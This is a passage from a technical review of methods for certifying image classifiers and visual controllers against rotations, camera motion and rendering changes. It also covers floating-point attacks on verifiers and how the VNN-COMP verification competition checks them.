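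GeoRobust is still a very good way to look for failures. It took 0.18 seconds per image on MNIST and 2.4 seconds for rotations on ImageNet with ResNet-50. With four transformation parameters, the ImageNet time rose to only 4.5 seconds. The paper used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, shift and scaling. The most robust, a large version of BEiT, fell from 85.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs to 65.6% under attack, and GeoRobust reported 58.2% as verified. GeoRobust also returns the transformation that caused each failure, so a user can confirm the failure by running the network once.

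Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, continue this line of work with a tool called H²V. It threads a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through every part of a box, through the range of parameters. A search over several parameters then becomes a search along one line. Points close together on the line can be much farther apart in the box, so the usual Lipschitz condition weakens to a *Hölder condition*. With $d$ parameters and positions $s$ and $t$ on the line, it reads

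$$|\ell(s) - \ell(t)| \le H\,|s-t|^{1/d}$$

With three parameters, halving this limit requires steps one-eighth as long, so the number of tests still grows quickly with the number of parameters.

H²V also estimates its constant $H$ during the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could converge to a local minimum and report an image as robust when it isn't. They identify conditions under which the method is provably sound and use heuristics to reduce the risk elsewhere. They found no incorrect results on a large set of problems from VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, and *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing whether verifiers are sound. They also applied H²V to image classifiers as large as ResNet-152 and to networks that classify video.

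### Is it fair to call these methods unsound?

The objection is fair for GeoRobust, and for H²V outside its proven conditions. A clean record on benchmarks is encouraging but doesn't give a probability that the next result is correct. A smoothing certificate from TSS or IndivSPT can also be wrong, but only with a small probability that the user chooses in advance and can reduce by taking more samples. That seems a much stronger guarantee than one based on an estimated constant with no stated error rate.

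Durand and colleagues criticise statistical verification because it is incomplete. A smoothed classifier may be right at every angle and still fail to get a certificate. Verifiers that use intervals or linear bounds are incomplete too, but their certificates, unlike those from smoothing, hold with certainty and apply to the original network.

The table compares the methods, with Cohen and colleagues' Super-DeepG as the deterministic example. The times were measured on different computers and over different ranges of angles, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

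| Method | What the result applies to | Strength of the guarantee | MNIST, time per image | ImageNet, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseSPT | Vote over angles | None | 0.97 s | 5.43 s |
| DistSPT | Vote over angles and noise | High confidence, for most images from the same source | 2.55 s | 85.58 s, random angles only |
| IndivSPT | Vote over angles and noise | High confidence, for the image received | 45.8 s | Not reported |
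| *TSS* | Vote over noise | 99.9% confidence, for a known original | 17.7 s | 1,201 s |
| GeoRobust | Original network | Sound only if the estimated slope is high enough and the search has found the right box | 0.18 s | 2.4 s |
| Super-DeepG | Original network | Certain | 0.40 s | Not reported |

Smoothing requires extra computation even after certification. The certificate applies to the vote, so a deployed system has to take the vote for every image it classifies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certifying one input usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies, and still describes this as a challenge. A system could use fewer copies for an ordinary prediction, but its vote would then be more likely to differ from the ideal vote that the certificate describes, or to be too close to decide the class.

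The same paper notes that randomized smoothing was designed for classification. The formula for $r$ compares the vote shares of classes, and a network that outputs a steering angle has no classes. Smoothing it would require a different rule for combining the outputs, such as taking their median, and a different proof.

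## From image rotation to camera motion

Rotating a picture matches only one of the ways a camera can turn. *Roll* is a turn about the direction the camera points, like tilting your head towards one shoulder. It rotates the picture in its own plane, so the methods in the earlier sections apply directly. *Yaw* turns the camera left or right, and *pitch* turns it up or down. Both slide the scene across the picture and change its perspective. For example, yaw makes a square sign slightly taller on one side than the other.

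### The homography

If a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, one formula connects every point $(u_0, v_0)$ of the first picture to the matching point $(u, v)$ of the second:

$$u = \frac{h_{11}u_0 + h_{12}v_0 + h_{13}}{h_{31}u_0 + h_{32}v_0 + h_{33}}, \qquad v = \frac{h_{21}u_0 + h_{22}v_0 + h_{23}}{h_{31}u_0 + h_{32}v_0 + h_{33}}$$

This mapping is a *homography*. The numerators can rotate, shift, stretch and shear the picture. The shared denominator represents depth and produces perspective, because dividing by a larger depth makes distant things smaller. If $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ are both 0, the denominator is constant and the mapping is *affine*, as are all the rotations, shifts, scalings and shears in the earlier sections.

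Durand and colleagues calculate the nine numbers from the camera's movement:

$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\right)K^{-1}$$

The matrix $K$ contains the focal length in pixels and the centre of the picture. $R$ is the camera's turn, $t$ is its change of position, and $n$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the flat surface. The formula is exact for an ideal pinhole camera if nothing blocks the view of the surface. (For a real lens, software must first correct the distortion.)

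If the camera turns without moving, $t$ is 0 and the formula no longer depends on the surface. The homography is then exact for a scene of any shape, because two objects on the same line of sight remain on the same line of sight. Once the camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, an effect called *parallax*, and the formula holds only for a flat scene.

For translations, Durand and colleagues assume that the camera is above flat ground, such as a road or runway. If a level camera at height $z$ moves sideways by $\Delta y$, a point $b$ pixels below the centre of the picture shifts by $b\,\Delta y/z$ pixels. This is exactly a shear, because the shift is zero at the horizon and grows steadily towards the bottom of the picture. Moving up or down stretches the picture vertically. Moving forward is more complicated than zooming in, because nearby ground expands faster in the picture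 than distant ground.

### From a yaw angle to a source point

A verifier needs the inverse mapping, as it does for rotation. Let $a$ and $b$ be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, $f$ the focal length and $\psi$ the yaw angle. The source point, also measured from the centre, is

$$\left(f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + a\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi},\;\; \frac{f\,b}{f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi}\right)$$

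A pixel's line of sight makes a horizontal angle $\alpha$ with the camera's axis, where $\tan\alpha = a/f$. Turning the camera adds $\psi$ to this angle, so the first coordinate equals $f\tan(\alpha+\psi)$.

This formula breaks down when $\alpha + \psi$ reaches 90°. The line of sight is then parallel to the original picture plane and never meets it, so the denominator is 0. As the angle passes 90°, the source point jumps from infinitely far away on one side to infinitely far away on the other. Beyond this angle, the formula no longer describes what the camera captures. After a half turn, for example, it returns the original picture upside down, though the camera now points in the opposite direction.

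Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72° and 90°, depending on the pixel. The largest yaw they tested was 20°, so the denominator never came close to 0. The smallest critical angle belongs to pixels at the edge of the picture, so their line of sight must be about 18° from the camera's axis. This implies a field of view of about 36°, or a focal length of about 42 pixels for a 28-by-28 MNIST image. With that focal length, a 5° turn has the following effect:

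| Pixel, measured from the centre | Source point, 5° roll | Source point, 5° yaw |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3.7, 0) |
| (13.5, 13.5) | (14.6, 12.3) | (17.7, 13.9) |
| (−13.5, 13.5) | (−12.3, 14.6) | (−9.6, 13.2) |

Roll leaves the centre in place and moves the corners by less than two pixels. Yaw mostly shifts the image, moving every source point by about four pixels. It also changes the perspective slightly, since the vertical coordinate grows on the right and shrinks on the left. Along one edge, the source points fall outside the original picture, so the software fills in padding where a real camera would record new scenery.

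### Bounding the pixels under yaw

The slope limit follows from the chain rule, as it did for rotation. The source point's horizontal speed is $f/\cos^2(\alpha+\psi)$, which increases as the line of sight moves away from the original axis. It is therefore highest at one end of any range of yaw angles, as is the vertical speed. Durand and colleagues also check the angle where $\alpha+\psi = 0$, but the horizontal speed is lowest there, so this check doesn't change the maximum.

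The sum of the two highest speeds, multiplied by the largest difference between neighbouring pixels, $D$, is a valid Lipschitz constant. For yaw between 0° and 5° with $D = 1$, the constant is about 42 per radian for a pixel at the centre and 55 at the corner. For rotation, it was 1 for the pixels around the centre and 27 at the corner. A degree of yaw can therefore change the picture much more than a degree of roll.

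The remaining steps come from PWL, in which Batten and colleagues fit several lines on each side and shift them until they are sound. Durand and colleagues use two lines per side and process the pixels in parallel. They also cut the range in half before the first step of the search for the worst violation. They compared their version with PWL on ordinary rotation, which both can handle. For CIFAR-10 and 5° rotations, their version computed the bounds in 99 seconds, compared with 910 for PWL. Its bounds were 1% tighter than PWL's at 5° and 7% tighter at 20°.

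### Results for digits, photographs and traffic signs

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the VNN-COMP verification competition on 100 images from each dataset, with black padding and without splitting the ranges. They passed the bounds to Venus, the complete verifier that Batten and colleagues also used. The table shows the percentage of images they certified. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign photographs.

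| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Cases that timed out | 0 | 2 | 178 |

Roll and sideways movement have the highest rates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Durand and colleagues point out that both are exactly affine, and that developers often include such changes in training. Roll's rate is probably also high because 5° of roll moves the picture much less than 5° of yaw or pitch.

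They also varied the range of yaw angles for MNIST:

| Largest yaw angle | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks "can be highly vulnerable" to camera motion. This may be true, but the table doesn't prove it, because each percentage is only a lower limit on the share of robust images. The researchers report no attack that would give an upper limit.

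An image can lack a certificate for several reasons. The network may misclassify it at some yaw angle, or may already misclassify the original image. Venus may have timed out, as it did in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, it certified 6% of the photographs under yaw and timed out on 50%, so with more time it could certify between 6% and 56%. Venus may also have found a counterexample that lies inside the enclosure but that no camera angle produces, as described earlier for rotation.

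Some of the failures are probably real. A 5° yaw shifts a digit by about four pixels, and Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network fell to 26% accuracy under rotations combined with shifts of up to three pixels. But the enclosure must also be loose over such a wide range, since it contains the average of the original digit and a copy four pixels away. Durand and colleagues mention splitting wide ranges as the usual remedy, and it worked well for rotation. Running the network on a grid of yaw angles could also have found real failures with little computation.

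For traffic signs, the result was 0% for all six movements. Durand and colleagues cite earlier evidence that these networks aren't robust even to pixel noise, so this may be only weak evidence about camera motion in particular.

### A runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible in a photograph taken during a landing approach. Its output would help a pilot decide whether to continue or abandon the approach. They trained it on LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels so that current verifiers could handle them. To separate the two classes clearly, they left out images in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly (91%) and missed 26 of the 187 runways.

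The verification used only images that the network classified correctly. It certified 16% of them for camera translations of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. Training included random rotations, shifts and perspective changes, but no method designed to improve robustness or certifiability.

The translation result is surprisingly low, given that 10 cm is a very small movement for an aircraft. From 50 m above the ground, moving 10 cm sideways shifts a 32-pixel picture by at most about 0.03 pixels. A shift that small seems unlikely to actually change the network's answer on most of the images.

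The tolerance in the search for the worst violation may explain part of the result. Durand and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 for the competition networks. If they used the same value here, the lower and upper bounds would be about 0.02 apart, or about five grey levels, even for a pixel that hardly changes. The verifier has to let every pixel vary independently by that much, which alone could prevent it from certifying a network without robustness training. Repeating the experiment with a smaller tolerance would show how much of the shortfall comes from the bounds.

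### Scenes with depth

In a room full of furniture, a moving camera reveals surfaces that other objects had hidden. No formula can recover these surfaces from a single photograph, so certification requires a three-dimensional model of the scene.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, produce the picture from a new camera position by projecting every point in a dense cloud of coloured points onto the picture plane. If several points land in the same pixel, the pixel takes the colour of the point nearest the camera. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction over pictures from many random camera positions.

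This avoids the main difficulty with voting over rotated images, where each rotation interpolates again and adds more blur. The program always starts from the same cloud, so two movements of 5 cm give exactly the same picture as one of 10 cm. The formula for the certified angle therefore needs no correction and gives a certified distance instead, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random camera positions along one axis. If $\sigma$ is 10 cm, certifying a movement of 10 cm requires a vote share of at least 84%.

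Hu and colleagues tested this on MetaRoom, a simulated set of 20 household objects, each on a small table in an empty room, with point clouds whose points are 2.5 mm apart. The test set has six views of each object from 2.8 m away. With 1,000 random positions per image and 99% confidence, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 81.7% of the images (98 of 120) for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. It also classified 81.7% correctly at all 100 positions in a grid search, so the method certified almost every image that this network, a ResNet-18, classified correctly throughout the range. However, moving 10 cm at this distance changes the object's size in the image by less than 4%.

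Smoothing also improved measured robustness. For sideways movements of up to 5 cm, a larger network's accuracy in the grid search rose from 63.3% to 80.0%.

The vote requires pictures from positions where the camera has never been, so the system needs the point cloud whenever it classifies an image. Projecting the cloud thousands of times is also slow. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), Hu and colleagues add the random noise to the pixels, as *TSS* does for rotation, instead of to the camera position. They report certified accuracy of about 80% with only 30% of the projected pictures.

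*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* presents a deterministic version, which divides the range of camera positions finely, computes linear bounds on every pixel and passes them to an ordinary network verifier. It covers much smaller movements. The MetaRoom benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses 32 by 56 pixel images and gives 0.01 mm and 0.00025° as examples of its ranges. The 0.01 mm range is ten thousand times smaller than the one Hu and colleagues certified by voting. The projection method probably contributes to this, because a pixel's value jumps whenever a different point becomes the nearest one in that pixel. The value therefore has no Lipschitz constant, as with nearest-neighbour interpolation.

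### Certified rendering

Newer scene models are smoother than point clouds and look more realistic. A *Gaussian splat* scene consists of up to a million soft, partly transparent coloured blobs fitted to ordinary photographs. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) uses a neural network to give the colour and opacity at every point in space. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the value of every pixel in a Gaussian splat picture over a range of camera positions. A later paper with the same main title (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds NeRFs and passes the pixel bounds to a network verifier.

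Both papers propagate linear bounds through the drawing program one operation at a time. Most operations are routine, but sorting the blobs by depth is difficult. Suppose two white blobs have opacities 0.8 and 0.5, and the first is always one unit nearer to the camera. The first contributes 0.8 to the pixel and the second contributes half of the remaining 0.2, for a total of 0.9.

Suppose camera movement makes the first blob's depth vary from −1 to 1 and the second's from 0 to 2, measured from a reference position. These ranges overlap, so a verifier that treats each range separately can't determine which blob is in front. It has to allow for either opacity in either place, so its bounds on the pixel run from 0.6 to 1.2, and the upper bound is brighter than white. Ji and colleagues replace sorting with a comparison of each pair of blobs. The camera movement shifts both depths equally, so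 their difference is always 1 and the verifier computes the pixel's value as exactly 0.9.

The bounds can still be very loose over long ranges. Li and colleagues measure the distance between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's colour, which is at most 1.73. For a camera moving up to 5 cm to either side in a reconstructed garden, the average distance was 1.10, while sampled pictures differed by only 0.08. Splitting the range into more pieces tightens the bounds but increases the running time. In a scene with trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the average distance from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the running time from 48 to 82 minutes.

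An earlier method does the same for scenes made of triangles, but covers only changes of position, not turns. Li and colleagues report that their method is 2 to 14 times faster "while preserving precision". Their measurements support this only for small movements. In one scene, doubling the movement left the older method's average distance at 0.05 but raised theirs from 0.07 to 0.24.

Ji and colleagues then certified networks using these bounds. In one test, a camera circled a model aircraft at a distance of 40 m, and they divided the circle into 62,832 pieces of about 0.006° each. For each task, the table shows the percentage of pieces in which the network was correct on all sampled pictures and the percentage they could certify. The second task is to estimate an object's position to within 20%, and the third is to detect it with enough confidence.

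| Task | Scene model | Correct on samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an aircraft, full circle | Gaussian splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Classify a truck, full circle | Gaussian splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Classify a car, full circle | NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |
| Locate a truck, 2 m range | NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 53 minutes |
| Detect an aircraft, 3.5 m range | NeRF | 92.2% | 80.4% | 2 hours |

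These percentages are shares of the camera positions around one object, not of the images in a test set. They show where a camera can safely be. The aircraft and the car were easiest to certify from the side, where more of the object is in view. For the truck in the second row, 40% of the circle remains undecided. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates assume the reconstructed scene is accurate.

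### Controllers that act on images

Robots and vehicles use pictures to decide what to do, and each action changes the next picture, so a proof about such a system has to cover the whole loop. The system's *state*, such as the angle and speed of an arm, determines the picture. A controller network computes an action from the picture, and the action determines the next state. The states the system can reach from a given set of starting states within a given number of steps form its *reachable set*. If an enclosure of this set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe for that number of steps.

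*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) computes such enclosures for simple simulated machines. The parts of a machine move differently, so rotating or shifting the whole picture can't reproduce their motion. Instead, each part gets its own picture and a *mask*, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. In Acrobot, a machine with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates by its own angle and also moves with the end of the first.

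DeepG, the tool by Balunović and colleagues, computes linear bounds on each part's picture and mask. With a background $Y_0$, two parts $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and masks $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the value of a pixel is

$$Y = (1-\alpha_2)\big[(1-\alpha_1)\,Y_0 + \alpha_1 Y_1\big] + \alpha_2 Y_2$$

The second part covers the first where they overlap. A verifier called CROWN replaces the products in this formula with linear bounds, then carries those bounds through the controller. Combining the resulting range of actions with the range of states gives an enclosure of the next states. Repeating the process from that enclosure gives an enclosure of the states one step later.

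Estornell and colleagues tested controllers with six layers on Acrobot, on a pendulum and on CartPole, in which a cart moves to balance a pole. The table shows the time in seconds to bound the picture for one step:

| Picture size | Acrobot | CartPole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.34 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 25 × 25 | 4.92 | 4.83 | 0.36 |
| 50 × 50 | 6.03 | 5.96 | 1.13 |
| 100 × 100 | 26.20 | 17.28 | 4.32 |

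The enclosures remained useful for several steps but grew looser with each one. One likely cause is that the method, as described, passes on a range of states and a range of actions without recording which action belongs to which state. Suppose a state lies between −1 and 1 and the controller always cancels it exactly, so the next state is 0. If the verifier has to allow every pairing of state and action, it computes a range from −2 to 2 instead, and the next step starts from that wider range.

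Larger pictures also gave looser enclosures, most clearly for Acrobot. Estornell and colleagues suggest that larger pictures may be harder to bound, or that the controllers trained on them may behave less predictably. Each picture size had its own controller, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends work on camera shifts to networks that control robots directly from images, and gives probabilistic guarantees on the robots' actions. It relies on training that shrinks the enclosure of the network's output, an approach similar to Yang and colleagues' certified training for rotation.

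Estornell and colleagues' method needs a model of how the machine moves and a scene that divides cleanly into parts. A simulator provides both. They acknowledge that using the results on a real machine would require further guarantees about how the simulation differs from reality.

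## From a certificate to a claim about a vision system

In their best MNIST result, Cohen and colleagues prove that, for 98 of the first 100 test digits, the network gives the right label at every angle from −30° to 30°, provided that software rotates the digit with bilinear interpolation and black padding and that all the arithmetic is exact. A developer who wants to claim that the system will read digits correctly when its camera tilts by up to 30° must also show that the deployed code matches the mathematical model, that a digital rotation matches what a tilted camera records, and that the tested images represent the ones the system will process.

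### Does the code match the model?

Small conventions can break the match. If software numbers the $n$ columns of a picture from 1 to $n$, the centre is at $(n+1)/2$. Cohen and colleagues' printed formula puts it at $n/2$, half a pixel away horizontally and vertically. This may be only loose notation, and their code may well be right. But in a real pipeline the difference would matter. At 30°, the wrong centre moves every source point by 0.18 pixels in one direction and 0.32 in the other. A pixel that should copy a single white pixel on a black background would then get the value

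$$(1 - 0.18)(1 - 0.32) \approx 0.56$$

instead of 1. A tight enclosure computed with one centre would leave out images that the other centre produces.

Durand and colleagues found problems of this kind when they rebuilt PWL, the tool by Batten and colleagues. They made half-pixel corrections to make the slopes exact, and added parameter values that PWL's search for the steepest slope had left out. Both changes affect the slope limit, and a limit that is too low can make an enclosure unsound. Durand and colleagues present the changes as improvements in accuracy and don't link them to any false certificate. Super-DeepG, the tool by Cohen and colleagues, takes its slope limits from PWL's code, so it seems worth checking for the same problems.

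To validate their version, Durand and colleagues compared the slope formulas with slopes measured along densely sampled pixel curves. They also made their copy of PWL reproduce the original's results bit for bit before changing it. These are sensible checks, but confidence in the proof tool itself still rests partly on testing.

The order in which a picture is shrunk and moved also matters. Durand and colleagues shrank their runway photographs to 32 by 32 pixels before certifying them. In an aircraft, the camera would move first and the software would shrink the picture afterwards. Good software averages neighbouring pixels to avoid jagged patterns when it shrinks a picture (*anti-aliasing*), and averaging before a movement gives a different result from averaging after it.

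Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Averaging them in pairs gives a small row of 0, 0.5, 0. If the scene moves one pixel to the right before the averaging, the small row becomes 0, 0, 0.5. Shifting the original small row by the same distance, now half a pixel, gives 0, 0.25, 0.25. A certificate for shifts of up to half a small pixel therefore may not cover the row that the deployed software computes.

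Cameras usually round brightness to one of 256 levels, which changes each value by up to 0.002. That is far more than the pixel intervals in FGV's CIFAR-10 certificates allow, so some of those certificates might not hold once rounding is included. To include it, a program only has to widen every pixel's bounds by half a grey level before it runs the verifier.

### Floating-point arithmetic

The proofs assume real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 in both. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

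*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how an attacker can use this to defeat a verifier. In a simplified version, the attacker adds the term $100(1 - s)$ to the score of one class, where $s$ is the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. In exact arithmetic $s$ is 1, so the term vanishes and a verifier can correctly certify the exact network. On a 32-bit system that adds from left to right, $s$ is 0 and that class gains 100 points on every image. The network therefore works normally until someone installs it on the hardware the attacker targeted.

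Careful verifiers round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. This guarantees that the interval contains the exact result, but not that it contains the deployed result. A verifier that adds the three numbers in the order $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gets an interval containing only 1, but a deployed network using the other order computes 0. Szász and colleagues prove that this gap affects interval analysis and its variants, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to their networks. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it still bounds the exact network instead of the deployed one.

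Other attacks exploit errors in the verifier's arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports that an attacker who can change a network's architecture or weights can make CROWN, the verifier Super-DeepG uses, return wrong results. Zombori and colleagues fooled a verifier by exploiting numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. Batten and colleagues and Durand and colleagues both used Venus, which also depends on a mixed-integer solver. A "deterministic" certificate is therefore certain only under exact arithmetic, although these attacks don't show that any published rotation certificate is false.

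How much this matters depends on where the network came from. A company that uses a verifier to vet a network from an outside supplier should take the attacks seriously. In a network that a team trained itself, rounding errors are probably tiny compared with most gaps between class scores, but they can still change the label when two scores are almost equal. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which reordering the additions alone produced wrong answers. A team can guard against this by requiring the proven lead to exceed a bound on the rounding error, though it has to derive that bound for its own software and hardware.

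*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks* recommends modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using *quantized* networks, which replace floating-point numbers with a small set of fixed values. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a way to make a proof hold for the deployed code.

### Who checks the verifiers?

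The main public check on verifiers is VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the competing tools on the same problems. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. Under the scoring rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided problem earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

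Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so if one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and accept it only if the network fails. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a valid counterexample. Zhou and colleagues designed the SoundnessBench benchmark to expose verifiers that produce such false proofs, and the 2026 competition included 60 of its problems.

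Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required every input to lie exactly within the limits and ran the network with a fixed version of one software library. If a counterexample works only within an output tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also has rounding errors, which can still decide the result in cases very close to the decision boundary.

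Verifiers have bugs, like other software. Agate, a new entry in 2026, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute error. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. A good competition score is evidence that a verifier is reliable on similar problems, but it doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

The competition does include camera motion. MetaRoom, the set of simulated household objects from the previous section, was in the main track of both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and the 2026 edition, where it supplied 100 problems. Two other benchmarks are geometric in a looser sense. In one, a neural network generates an image of the view ahead of a car at a given distance from an obstacle, and the verifier has to show that a second network estimates the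 distance correctly. In the other, a picture is generated from inputs that include a taxiing aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a network uses the picture to steer the aircraft.

Several of the other image benchmarks use pixel noise. The traffic-sign benchmark, for example, varies every pixel by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. A high rank in VNN-COMP is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool encloses rotated images.

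The competition's file format may have contributed to this. Its first version couldn't express general linear constraints between variables, so there was no direct way to write an enclosure with sloping bounds. It also had no sines or cosines, so the team proposing a benchmark about electrical power had to build these functions into the network, much as Mohapatra and colleagues did for image transformations. Version 2.0, introduced in 2026, handles nonlinear operations, so a rotation benchmark should now be easier to write.

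### A tilted camera takes a new picture

Rotating a photograph in software, even perfectly, is different from tilting the camera, which takes a new photograph. The difference is easiest to see at the edges. Rotating a square picture by 30° leaves about 15% of the new frame without source pixels, and rotating it by 10° leaves about 7%. Filling these areas with black is harmless for MNIST, where the digits already have black margins, but it gives a photograph of a road black corners that a tilted camera would not produce.

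Durand and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They certified the same CIFAR-10 network for yaw with five kinds of padding:

| Padding | Certified, yaw 0° to 2.5° | Certified, yaw 0° to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Repeat the edge pixel | 42% | 8% |
| Reflect the image at its edge | 42% | 9% |
| Wrap around from the opposite edge | 35% | 7% |

Reflecting the image instead of filling with black raised the rate by eight points at 2.5° with the same network and camera movement, so the certificate evidently depends on how the software fills the columns that come into view. With the field of view estimated in the previous section, a yaw of 2.5° brings in only about two new columns out of 32.

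Durand and colleagues attribute this to stark borders, which make the pictures unlike those the network learned from. Another possible cause is that a black border beside a bright pixel steepens the pixel function, which loosens the bounds. The verifier could then certify fewer images even if the network handled the border well. Wrapping would have the same problem because it puts unrelated parts of the scene side by side, and it did hardly better than black borders. An attack on the same images would help separate the two explanations.

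No padding rule makes a transformed image equivalent to a real photograph. Durand and colleagues note in their supplement that padding adds content that was never in the scene, whereas a true change of view can also hide some objects behind others. For rotation in the picture plane, a developer can often avoid padding by starting from a larger photograph. If the original is 1.37 times the width and height of the network's input, every source point stays inside it for rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

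Noise also differs between a digitally rotated picture and one taken by a physically tilted camera. At a point halfway between four pixels, bilinear interpolation averages all four, which halves the standard deviation of independent sensor noise. The tilted camera records full noise in every pixel. The digitally rotated picture is therefore smoother, and a tight enclosure around it may exclude the real one. A larger allowance at each pixel would cover both this noise and the rounding to grey levels, as in Singh and colleagues' early test, which combined rotation with a small change at every pixel.

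The axis of rotation can also be wrong. Software turns the picture about its centre, but when an aircraft rolls, a camera mounted on its wing moves up or down as well as rotating, which adds parallax.

A developer could test this part of the claim by photographing the same scene at measured angles and counting how many pixels fall outside the computed bounds. If many do, the certificate describes software rotation well but not the images the camera takes.

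### From tested images to future ones

Each certificate covers one image, so a claim about future images has to be statistical. Suppose a developer draws 100 images at random and certifies 98. The true share of certifiable images among all those the sample represents could be higher or lower than 98%. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which Fischer and colleagues use for their sampled error bounds, gives a 95% confidence interval. Its lower end is the share $p$ at which 98 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

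$$\sum_{k=98}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k} = 0.025$$

The solution is about 93.0%, and the same reasoning for the upper end gives 99.8%. The table shows the method applied to results from earlier sections, as if the images were random samples.

| Result | Certified | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG, MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 of 100 | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| Super-DeepG, CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 65 of 100 | 55% to 74% |
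| Super-DeepG, TinyImageNet, rotation ±5° | 18 of 100 | 11% to 27% |
| FGV, MNIST, rotation ±30° | 94.2% of 10,000 | about 93.7% to 94.7% |

Small differences between networks mean little when measured on 100 images. Two tools run on the same 100 images are easier to compare, because any difference in their results comes from images that one tool certified and the other didn't.

Cohen and colleagues followed earlier papers in using the first 100 test images instead of a random sample. This makes results comparable between papers, but it leaves the interval above without a firm basis, because the order of a dataset isn't always arbitrary. MNIST's documentation describes the first 5,000 test digits as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so a result on the first 100 probably overstates the share for the whole test set. Drawing 100 images at random would take no extra computation.

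A random sample represents only the collection it comes from. Results on ten thousand MNIST digits don't show how well a system reads a muddy number plate, or results on daytime runway images how well it handles night landings. Images from the same video also resemble each other, so 100 frames from five landings give much less information than 100 frames from 100 separate landings. Durand and colleagues therefore divided their runway classifier's data by landing approach, so that no approach supplied both training and test images.

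Their certification rates, however, cover only pictures that the network had already classified correctly. The 16% certified for movements of 10 cm therefore corresponds to about 14% of all test pictures, if the certified sample was typical.

Fischer and colleagues distinguish between computing a certification score in advance on test images and computing an individual guarantee for each new image as it arrives. They write that the choice depends on "the application and regulatory constraints."

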